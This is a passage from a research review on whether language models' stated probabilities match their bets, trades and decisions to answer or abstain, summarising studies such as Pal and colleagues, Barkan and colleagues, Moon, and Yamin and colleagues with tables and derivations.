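The worked example in the betting prompt is one possible explanation. In the logarithmic version that Pal and colleagues published, the example bettor's probability is ten points above the price, so the bettor backs Yes. A model that copied this choice would back Yes on every question. If its earlier confidence had been below the price on 60% of the questions, only 40% of its bets would match that confidence, even though its choices would be the same under both utility functions. Reversing the example, or rewording each question so that Yes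 and No swapped places, would test this.

Calling the choice a bet may also have mattered, since Smolin and Wilder found that this wording made weaker models more reluctant to act. But reluctance would mainly make models bet smaller amounts, and doesn't obviously explain why a model would back the wrong side when it had to pick one.

Newer models have replaced all seven that Pal and colleagues tested, and there is some evidence that they trade better. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders separate clues about a yes-or-no question and let them trade, to see whether the price would move to the right answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than earlier models in the three easier versions of the task. They did no better in the hardest version, which required several steps of reasoning about what the other traders knew.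 Their prices in that version tended to stay near 0.5, while the earlier models' prices had been far from 0.5 in the wrong direction. The experiment measured the accuracy of prices, so it doesn't show whether newer models' bets match their stated probabilities.

### Reports that disagree with each other

No set of bets can match a model's reports if the reports contradict one another. Pal and colleagues tested this with records from diabetes patients. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements, used token probabilities to estimate how likely it thought diabetes was, then revealed the rest and measured its confidence again. They compared the second estimate with the one obtained by applying Bayes' theorem to the model's own earlier estimates. The average squared difference ranged from 0.06 for Llama to 0.25 for the least consistent model, or typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage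 points. For every model except GPT-4o, the first estimate predicted the diagnosis better than the second, even though the second used more information.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for contradictions among forecasts about share prices and found much smaller ones. On each of 100 occasions, the researchers put 14 related questions about a share to GPT-OSS-120B, then constructed Dutch books against its answers. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% on only six occasions. Results for other models in the study varied, but contradictions of this size are too small to explain bets on the wrong side in at least a fifth of cases. The diabetes results are large enough, but they come from single-letter answers, and Kim and Kang showed how much token probabilities can depend on the surrounding text.

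### Asking for help and standing firm

Pal and colleagues ran two more tests that didn't involve money. In one, they gave models 400 trivia questions and a search tool. They told the models that the tool was reliably correct and that they should use it only when unsure. A consistent model should search less often as its confidence rises. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones.

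These tests don't require any assumption about how the model values points or money. The researchers divided each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the groups had the expected order. A score of 1 means the order was perfect, and −1 means it was exactly reversed. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a model that kept 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones could still score 1.

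When users challenged their answers, the models were moderately consistent. Across four sets of questions on computer code, facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics, GPT-4o Mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The GPT models were the most consistent when challenged but usually bet on the wrong side, so a good result in one kind of choice is a poor guide to how a model will do in another.

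The result also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On the factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 with repeated sampling but −0.89 with token probabilities, meaning it gave up its confident answers more readily than its doubtful ones. Asking the models to add a confidence figure to their first answer raised the average score by 0.19 with sampling but only 0.01 with token probabilities.

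### Calibration is a poor guide to consistency

Pal and colleagues used another 127 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known to compare consistency in betting with accuracy. Across their experiments, models that performed better on a task tended to be somewhat more consistent. Calibration had little to do with consistency, and in some cases the better-calibrated models were less consistent. These correlations are rough because they are based on only seven models.

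A comparison of the three confidence measures points the same way:

| Confidence measure | Average calibration error | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 |
| Stated confidence | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Token probability | 0.428 | 0.472 |

Stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as repeated sampling, but it had the weakest connection with what the models did, and sampling predicted their choices much better. Calibration alone would therefore have given little reason to prefer either measure.

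Pal and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap between confidence and action. The measures may fail to capture the belief that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief and instead work out a new answer for each prompt. They think both contribute. They recommend testing confidence measures against a model's choices as well as against the truth.

### Stakes in an invented currency

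The size of a model's bets may be informative even if the model never states a probability. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six models answer 100 questions in mathematics and logic, then asked three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, to predict which answers were correct. In half of the runs, the predictors only said yes or no. In the other half, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins. They saw the results after each of four rounds.

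Predictions were correct 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without. With only nine runs of each kind, a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points between the first and last rounds with stakes, compared with 2.9 without. Almost half of that difference arose because predictors with stakes started worse, with 75.3% accuracy in the first round compared with 79.4% for those without.

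Stake size carried more information:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco interprets the size of a bet as a signal of confidence that a yes or no doesn't provide. But part of the pattern may arise because the predictors became both richer and more accurate as the game went on. They had 150 bets to make in each round, so in the first round they could stake an average of at most 6,667 coins per bet. By the last round, their average capital was 4.3 million coins, enough for almost 29,000 per bet. The predictors could therefore bet more when they already knew more about the six models. Comparing large and small bets within each round would remove this effect.

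The stakes can't be converted directly into probabilities either. At even odds, the Kelly formula for the fraction of coins to stake is f = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, so staking 1,000 coins out of a million would imply a belief of 50.05%. Bets of that size or smaller were right almost three quarters of the time. But the formula applies to one bet at a time, and these predictors had to divide their coins among 150. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round, apparently out of caution until it had seen some results. It was right 70% of the time, but its equal stakes can't be used to rank its confidence in the predictions.

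Todasco didn't ask the models for separate probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether their stakes matched the probabilities they would have stated. It does show that a model's bets can contain useful information about its accuracy.

### Forecasts and positions in markets

Trading involves both a forecast and a position, but many trading experiments don't let the model choose the position, so they can't test whether its actions match its stated beliefs. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models give probabilities for events on the prediction market Kalshi, and a fixed rule converts those probabilities into simulated trades.

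In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) logged probabilities, prices and stakes on another prediction market, Polymarket, but their software set each stake at a quarter of the Kelly amount, subject to limits on risk. They then replayed the same forecasts with different trading rules. Staking $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Staking more when the forecast was further from the price lost 55.5%, because the forecasts furthest from the price included some that were confidently wrong. The full system, which also rejected the riskiest trades, gained 15.9%. These figures come from only a few dozen trades, but they show why profit is a poor measure of a model's beliefs, since the same forecasts produced a large loss under one rule and a gain under another.

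Other experiments give the model control over its trades but don't record a separate probability to compare them with. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet through a season of English football, with instructions to maximize the long-run growth of their money. Every model lost money on average. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5%, so a model that agreed with the bookmakers would also have lost. Grady and colleagues also found that the models adapted poorly and made too little allowance for errors in their own estimates. The losses don't show whether the models' stakes matched their beliefs, because even a forecaster more accurate than the public can go broke if it misjudges its advantage on some bets.

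Position sizes outside the laboratory can be even less informative about a model's confidence. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two groups of trading agents for six months and found that a slider setting determined how much they borrowed to trade, even though the volatility of what they traded varied almost sixfold. An observer who inferred the model's confidence from the size of a position would have mistaken the effect of the slider setting for confidence.

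*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), which recorded both forecasts and freely chosen orders, provides the best market evidence against Pal and colleagues. It used simulated stock markets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3. In each of 20 rounds, every trader forecast the share price at several future dates and decided how many shares to buy or sell. Traders who expected higher returns were more likely to buy. When the expected return over the shortest period was ten percentage points higher, the chance of buying was about five percentage points higher, after allowing for differences between traders, rounds and markets.

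Ouyang and Sui call this a much tighter link than the one among human investors. The comparison is loose, because the human investors were managing real savings, faced trading costs, and may have rarely looked at their accounts. Still, the forecasts and trades agreed in direction much more reliably than the results of Pal and colleagues would suggest.

The difference may come from the order in which the models forecast and bet. Ouyang and Sui point out that a model's forecast becomes part of the text it reads when it decides what to trade, so a model that has just predicted a price rise can buy only because buying fits the prediction. Pal and colleagues asked for the probability and the bet in separate prompts, so their models had no earlier figure to copy. A match between forecast and bet is therefore weaker evidence that both reflect the same belief when they occur in one conversation than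 when they occur in separate ones. An experimenter could test for copying by replacing the model's forecast with a different number before it trades and checking whether its orders follow the replacement.

Even with the forecast in view, belief wasn't the only influence on the trades. After allowing for the models' forecasts, Ouyang and Sui found that the models were about three percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the share price was above what they had paid. Human investors also tend to sell winners and keep losers. The purchase price doesn't affect what a share will be worth, so an observer who inferred beliefs from these sales would wrongly conclude that the models had become more pessimistic.

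## Experiments in which models decide whether to answer or take on a task

Pal and colleagues made their models bet on one side of every question. But a model answering ordinary questions can usually decline, and if it loses points for wrong answers, each answer it gives is a bet that it is right. An experimenter can then infer something about the model's confidence from which questions it answers, without offering it money or odds.

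### How a penalty turns an answer into a bet

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns nothing, answering breaks even when the model's confidence is k/(1 + k). With no penalty this threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making. The threshold is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.75 when k is 3, 0.91 when k is 10 and 0.99 when k is 100. Heavy penalties therefore test only the top of the confidence scale. A model that is 95% sure should answer at a penalty of 10 and decline at 100, but if it rounds its confidence to the nearest 10%, it can't state a confidence that fits both choices.

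Experimenters present the same bet in other ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, subtract the threshold from the score of every answer, right or wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, the three rules are:

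| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | +1 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Threshold subtracted | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

Adding 3 to each number in the top row and then dividing by 4 gives the middle row. Subtracting 0.75 from each number in the middle row gives the bottom row. Neither step changes which choice is best, so a model that maximises its expected score should answer the same questions under all three.

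### Ten models and a rising penalty

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on which all ten were wrong more often than right. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. They told the models the scoring rule but not the threshold, and asked for a best answer and a numerical confidence. The models could reply "ABSTAIN" instead.

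Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose. This is appropriate, because the size of the penalty is no evidence about whether an answer is right. Abstention also hardly changed, although it should have risen steeply.

At penalties of up to 5, most choices fitted the models' stated confidence, since the models usually reported more than the threshold and answered. The fit broke down at penalties of 10 and above. These are the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at those penalties:

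| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit it | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

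Scores are points per question divided by 1 + k, so that results under different penalties can be compared. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Each of the ten models would have scored between 0.31 and 0.69 higher by following its stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's gain of 0.45 would equal about 5 points per question at a penalty of 10.

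However, none of the ten would have done better than always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent and had the least to gain from becoming more consistent. Its answers were usually wrong, but its stated confidence was often above even these high thresholds.

The mismatches also differed in size between models. When a choice didn't match the stated confidence, Wang and colleagues recorded how far that confidence was from the threshold. Dividing their averages by the share of such choices gives an average distance of about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 46 for GPT-5-nano. Rounding could explain many of Qwen's mismatches but not GPT-5-nano's.

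Smets's theory similarly distinguishes an agent's support for an answer from the probability it uses to bet. If the answer can only be right or wrong, an agent with support s for it can have a betting probability of at most (1 + s)/2. Support of 0.82 can therefore justify answering at a penalty of 10, where the betting probability must be at least 0.91. If GPT-5-nano's reports were degrees of support, its average of 0.51 couldn't justify answering at any penalty above about 3.

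An appetite for risk is no better an explanation. To answer with 50% confidence when a wrong answer loses 100 points, a model would have to care no more about losing 100 points than about gaining 1. More likely, the penalty had little influence on the decision. If so, answering at a penalty of 100 doesn't imply that the model was 99% sure.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This made almost no difference. But the researchers asked for a "best answer" in both versions of the prompt, which may have encouraged the models to give one.

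On the school mathematics questions, GPT-5-nano did slightly better by not following its stated confidence. It reported 81% confidence on average but was almost always right. Across all penalties it scored 0.434, and it would have scored 0.425 if it had abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold.

### Contracts for programming work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so the threshold for accepting was a 0.5 chance of success. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program was correct. Each run had nine contracts, and the model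 could see the earlier ones when it considered the next.

Barkan and colleagues drew the programming tasks from two groups, 271 that every model could do and 193 that none could. They ran each of the 512 arrangements of possible and impossible tasks in nine places once, so half of the tasks were possible. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would make nothing on average.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the decisions followed from the stated chances of success. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time. Within each group, they looked for the cutoff in stated chance that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. The best cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

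They used the cutoffs to estimate how much each model valued money. At its cutoff a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is utility. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one at a time. For example, if the cutoff is 0.6 when the model has no money, then 0.6 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −1.5. Losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much to this model as gaining one. All the models came out as risk-averse, whatever their profits or losses so far.

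Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were more or less rational given their estimated chances of success, and were bad because those estimates were too high. A model with a cutoff of 0.6 that estimated an 80% chance of success on every contract would accept them all and make nothing, although its estimates implied an expected profit of 60 cents on each.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues count it in the models' favour that utility always rose with wealth, as a rational agent's should. But the equation can be rearranged as

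u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − c)/c] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

so any cutoffs between 0 and 1 give a utility function that rises with wealth. The models could have failed only the test of how well the cutoffs predicted their decisions, and that test is easy for a model that accepts almost everything. If it accepts 95% of contracts, a cutoff below all its estimates predicts 95% of its decisions. The result means more for models that declined often.

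### What experience of failure changed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those models, was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, which was the share it could complete, and its profits rose. Its estimates already separated possible tasks from impossible ones better than chance, so declining the contracts it rated lowest removed more failures than successes, even though its ability to tell them apart had not improved. For example, if a model accepts 50 contracts out of 100 and 35 of them succeed, it makes $20 instead of nothing.

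The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make larger profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions and still made almost no profit. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, although half the tasks were impossible.

Sonnet's estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strong risk aversion, because a risk-averse model has a high cutoff for accepting contracts, and a small drop in its estimates can put many contracts below it. Alternatively, Sonnet may have learned that its estimates were too high and allowed for this when deciding, without correcting the numbers it reported. The prompt encouraged this by telling models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful.

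A model that gives itself a 75% chance of success but declines the task might dislike a 25% risk of losing, or it might be acting on a belief that its chance is below half. The fitted utility function can't distinguish these explanations, because it is fitted on the assumption that the stated figure is the model's belief. Under the second interpretation, Sonnet's reports and choices disagreed, and its choices were more accurate.

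### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict less than the conclusions. Wang and colleagues also found that most choices fitted stated confidence when penalties were low. Barkan and colleagues used only one threshold, 0.5, so their experiment can't show whether a model responds to changes in the stakes.

The studies also used different standards of consistency. Barkan and colleagues accepted whatever cutoff best fitted a model's decisions, while Wang and colleagues required the cutoff that maximises expected points. For example, a model that accepted every contract it rated above 70% and declined the rest would be perfectly consistent by the first standard, but by the second it would be wrong to decline a contract it rated at 60%.

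The order in which a model gives its confidence, answer and decision may also matter. Barkan and colleagues' models wrote down a probability immediately before deciding, so they could make the decision fit the number, like the traders in Ouyang and Sui's markets. They also had to decide before writing any code, with hidden reasoning turned off. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for the answer before the confidence figure, so a model had to discard an answer it had already worked out if it wanted to abstain.

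Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effect of wording directly, using 12 versions of four small open models and 500 factual questions. The basic prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a threshold, and promised a matching reward for abstaining. Moon then changed one line at a time. These were the average results with a threshold of 0.75, except for one prompt that mentioned no threshold:

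| Prompt | Questions on which models abstained |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule with a request to be brief | 9% |
| Scoring rule alone | 20% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Scoring rule, with replies limited to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when replies were limited to an answer or "I abstain", and by 5.5 points with the scoring rule alone. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed belief can justify. These reversals affected up to 40% of the questions.

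Barkan and colleagues' models also had to choose between two named replies, YES and NO. Moon's results suggest that this would make models decline more often, but not that it would make their decisions follow their stated probabilities. When Moon's models stated their confidence in a separate conversation, they answered only about 6 percentage points more often when that confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Decisions matched stated probabilities much more closely in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the models gave the number and the decision in the same reply, though the experiment also used larger models and a different task.

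The models barely followed the threshold even when they were told how likely they were to be right. Moon also showed them one of their own answers, told them its probability of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. This rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded clearly to a supplied probability, but raising the threshold still had little effect on which of their own answers they gave.

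Models may also respond to one part of a scoring rule more than another. *I-CALM* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5 mini earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one and earned 0.4 for abstaining. Under these rules, answering has the higher expected score only if the probability of being right is above 0.7. About 42% of the answers the model gave were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves the threshold above 0.99, but the error rate stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut the error rate to 29%. The model still answered some questions, even though a right answer then earned 39 points less than abstaining.

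The strongest models in these experiments did respond to the threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored less than they would have by always abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also provides evidence that a model's confidence helps predict when it will abstain. Not all language models ignore the stakes, therefore, and results from the small models in Moon's study may not apply to the much stronger ones released since.

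### Training models to abstain

Adam Kalai and three colleagues had argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests teach models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0. The paper proposed stating a threshold, t, in the prompt and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each error. This is the earlier formula solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 points (the paper's examples wrongly give 2).

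"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines *behavioural calibration* as answering when the chance of being right is above a threshold stated in the prompt, and abstaining otherwise. An auditor can test this by comparing right and wrong answers across several thresholds. The model doesn't have to state a probability, so the test can't show whether its stated confidence matches its choices.

Rewarding a model under this rule doesn't reliably teach it to follow the threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems with a random threshold in each prompt. It learned to refuse more often, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold. It refused too much even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

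Terven and colleagues had a similar problem with the larger Qwen3-14B. They trained it on trivia questions at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it on new questions at 0.65 and 0.85. At 0.85, for example, a right answer scored 0.15, a wrong one scored -0.85 and "IDK" scored 0. They compared four versions of this training with an approach that left the model unchanged and used a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong.

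| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of the four trained models | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Untrained model's own check of its answers, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

All four trained models scored much better than the untrained one, mainly by answering fewer questions. But they had learned to be cautious in general more than to follow a threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the best model answered fell by only about 2 percentage points. The effect was about the same in a model whose training prompts mentioned different thresholds but whose rewards always used 0.75.

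One reason may be that training samples eight replies to a question and compares each reward with the average of the others. If all eight are answers, the right ones earn 1 − t and the wrong ones −t, where t is the threshold. The difference is always 1, so t cancels out of the comparison. The model learns about the threshold only when the replies include both answers and abstentions. Differences between the four versions were also inconsistent across training runs, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

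The selector answered more questions than the recalibrated check and made fewer errors. It also responded to the threshold, because software withheld an answer when the selector's estimate was below t. But its estimates were less reliable on a different set of questions, where 43% of the answers it released were wrong and it scored slightly worse than it would have by always abstaining.

Training a model to decide when to answer can make it appear to follow a threshold, but the behavior is fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 93% when Moon also asked it to keep the reply to a few words. After training at four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but asking for brevity still removed its caution. Qwen2.5-7B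 learned the task better and scored above zero at 0.75, a threshold not used in its training.

### Whether training changes stated confidence

A model that learns to abstain more often may have become less sure of its answers, or it may now require more confidence before answering. If its reports reflect what it believes, its stated confidence should fall in the first case and stay the same in the second. These studies don't settle which happens, because Terven and colleagues did not ask for a confidence figure and instead calculated their scores from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False", while Moon trained decisions and stated confidence in separate copies of the model.

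Stated confidence does change if training targets it directly. After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues had the model give a probability, p, with each answer, and calculated its reward as though it had faced every threshold from 0 to 1, answering at those below p and abstaining at those above. Averaged over all the thresholds, the reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

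2pq − p²,

which is highest when p equals q. An honest report is therefore the best policy for a model that knows its chances. This is the Brier score in another form, and the derivation shows that the Brier score is an average over bets at every possible price.

The trained model's reports were about as well calibrated on factual questions as those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had been trained on mathematics and answered far fewer of the questions correctly. When Moon tried to train stated confidence, two of three copies of OLMo 3 learned to output 29% for almost everything, while Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its figures usefully.

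In Wu and colleagues' system, software applies the abstention rule after the model has replied, so the system always abstains when the model's stated confidence is below the threshold. This guaranteed agreement between reports and abstentions is useful for safety, but it is not evidence that the model would act on its stated confidence if it made the decision itself.

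## Statistical tests of whether reports and decisions share one belief

An observer can infer a probability from a model's bet or abstention only if they know what the model is trying to achieve. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by assuming nothing about what the model values. They test whether any utility function could make the model's decisions fit its stated probabilities. If none could, the stated probabilities are not the beliefs behind the decisions. The first version of the paper appeared in February 2026, and they later revised the theory and one of the tests.

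### A nearly rational agent

Even a sensible agent sometimes picks the worse option, so a test that allowed no mistakes would fail everyone. The agent in the revised study holds a belief p that a patient is ill, and it values each action a by its expected utility,

v(a, p) = p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy).

Instead of always taking the action with the highest value, the nearly rational agent sets the chance, q(a), that it will take each action, and picks the chances that maximise

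Σ q(a) × v(a, p) − C(q).

C is a cost that depends on the chances and usually leads the agent to spread its choices over several actions. It can be any strictly convex function, meaning that a mixture of two different sets of chances has a lower cost than the average of their costs. The experimenter doesn't need to know u or C, but both must be the same for every patient.

With one common cost function, an agent offered a bet worth D points on average accepts it with probability 1/(1 + e^−D). The bet from the first section gains 1 point or loses 3, so at a belief of 0.75 it is worth nothing on average and the agent accepts half the time. The agent accepts 55% of the time at a belief of 0.80, where the bet is worth 0.2 points, and 69% of the time at 0.95, where it is worth 0.8 points. The agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose more points on average. Evidence against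 such an agent therefore has to come from a pattern over many decisions, not from one refusal at 0.80.

### Decisions must reveal nothing more about the outcome

The agent never sees whether the patient is ill. It sees the patient's details, forms a belief and chooses an action, and the details affect the choice only through the belief. Two patients who leave it with the same belief therefore have the same chance of receiving each action. It follows that, among all the patients at a given belief, the agent must treat the ill and the healthy alike:

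Pr(a | p, ill) = Pr(a | p, healthy).

Yamin and colleagues call this property sufficiency, because the belief contains everything about the outcome that the agent used in its decision. If a model's stated probability is its belief, the equation must also hold with the stated probability in place of p.

Suppose a model reports a 40% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, 40 of whom are ill, and diagnoses the disease in 45 of them:

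| | Diagnosed | Not diagnosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Sufficiency would require the model to diagnose the same share of both groups, or about 18 of the ill patients and 27 of the healthy ones. Instead, it diagnosed 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy. Two thirds of the patients it diagnosed were ill, compared with 18% of those it did not diagnose. The model had given all these patients the same number, so it must have used information missing from that number when it made its decisions.

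The reports in this example are perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the patients were ill, but a badly calibrated model can also pass the test. If 70 of the 100 patients had been ill and the model had diagnosed 45% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, its reported 40% would be far too low, but its decisions would still be consistent with that figure.

Attitudes to risk can't explain a failure either. The proof also covers an agent that weighs losses more heavily than gains, or that exaggerates small probabilities, as long as the patient affects these habits only through the agent's belief.

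### Choices must shift in one direction

As illness becomes more probable, actions that turn out well for ill patients become more attractive. Let d(a) be how much better action a turns out if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy:

d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy).

When the belief rises from p to p′, the value of action a changes by (p′ − p) × d(a).

Let q be the agent's chances of taking each action at p, and q′ its chances at p′. Each set is the best one at its own belief, so

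Σ q(a) v(a, p) − C(q) ≥ Σ q′(a) v(a, p) − C(q′)

Σ q′(a) v(a, p′) − C(q′) ≥ Σ q(a) v(a, p′) − C(q).

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves

(p′ − p) × Σ [q′(a) − q(a)] d(a) ≥ 0.

Since p′ is larger than p, the average of d(a) over the agent's choices can't fall as its belief rises. This is the weak form of the monotonicity condition. The strict form adds that the average must rise whenever the chances change, because a strictly convex cost leaves only one best set of chances at each belief.

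With two actions, the condition means that the share of patients the model diagnoses must move in one direction as its stated probability rises. A third action, such as deferring the decision, makes the test harder because nobody knows the model's d for deferral. Yamin and colleagues therefore have a computer search for values of d that would make the average rise at every step. Suppose a model's choices were as follows:

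| Stated probability | Diagnoses disease | Defers | Rules disease out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

If d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. The model passes the test even though it deferred most often in the middle.

The search is lenient because it accepts any values of d that work, including perverse ones. A model would still pass if it diagnosed a disease less often when it reported a higher probability of that disease.

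### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning on whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, colic, or a fever. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times each. The heart and diabetes cases came from hospital records and a national health survey, and a paediatric expert built the statistical models behind the other two tasks. One prompt asked for a probability. Another, in a separate context, asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The second prompt did not specify how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, so each model could use its own weighting.

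All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The researchers measured the mutual information between decision and outcome for cases with similar reports, which would be zero if the decision revealed nothing more, and every estimate was reliably above zero. To see how much this mattered, they trained a separate program to predict each decision from the stated probability, then gave it the true diagnosis as well. The table shows the reduction in prediction error:

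| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

For GPT-5 with high reasoning, adding the true diagnosis gave an improvement of less than 5% on three of the four tasks, so the model's stated probabilities contained nearly all the information about the outcome that its decisions used. With minimal reasoning, the average improvement was more than twice as large.

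The two measures sometimes give different results. Llama's decisions about colic had the highest mutual information of all 16 pairings, but knowing the true diagnosis did not detectably improve predictions of those decisions. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 12 pairings, so the claim that all 16 failed depends on mutual information.

Random variation in the reports could also cause failures. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the stated probabilities typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points. Suppose a model's usual estimate is 30% for half of its patients and 50% for the other half, both accurate, and each report is randomly ten points too high or too low. Patients from both halves will then get reports of 40%. If the model diagnoses only the patients it usually puts at 50%, then among patients with a 40% report, half of those it diagnoses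 will be ill, compared with 30% of the others. The model will fail the test even though its usual estimate explains every decision. Averaging the five reports on each patient before running the test would show how much of the failure is due to random variation.

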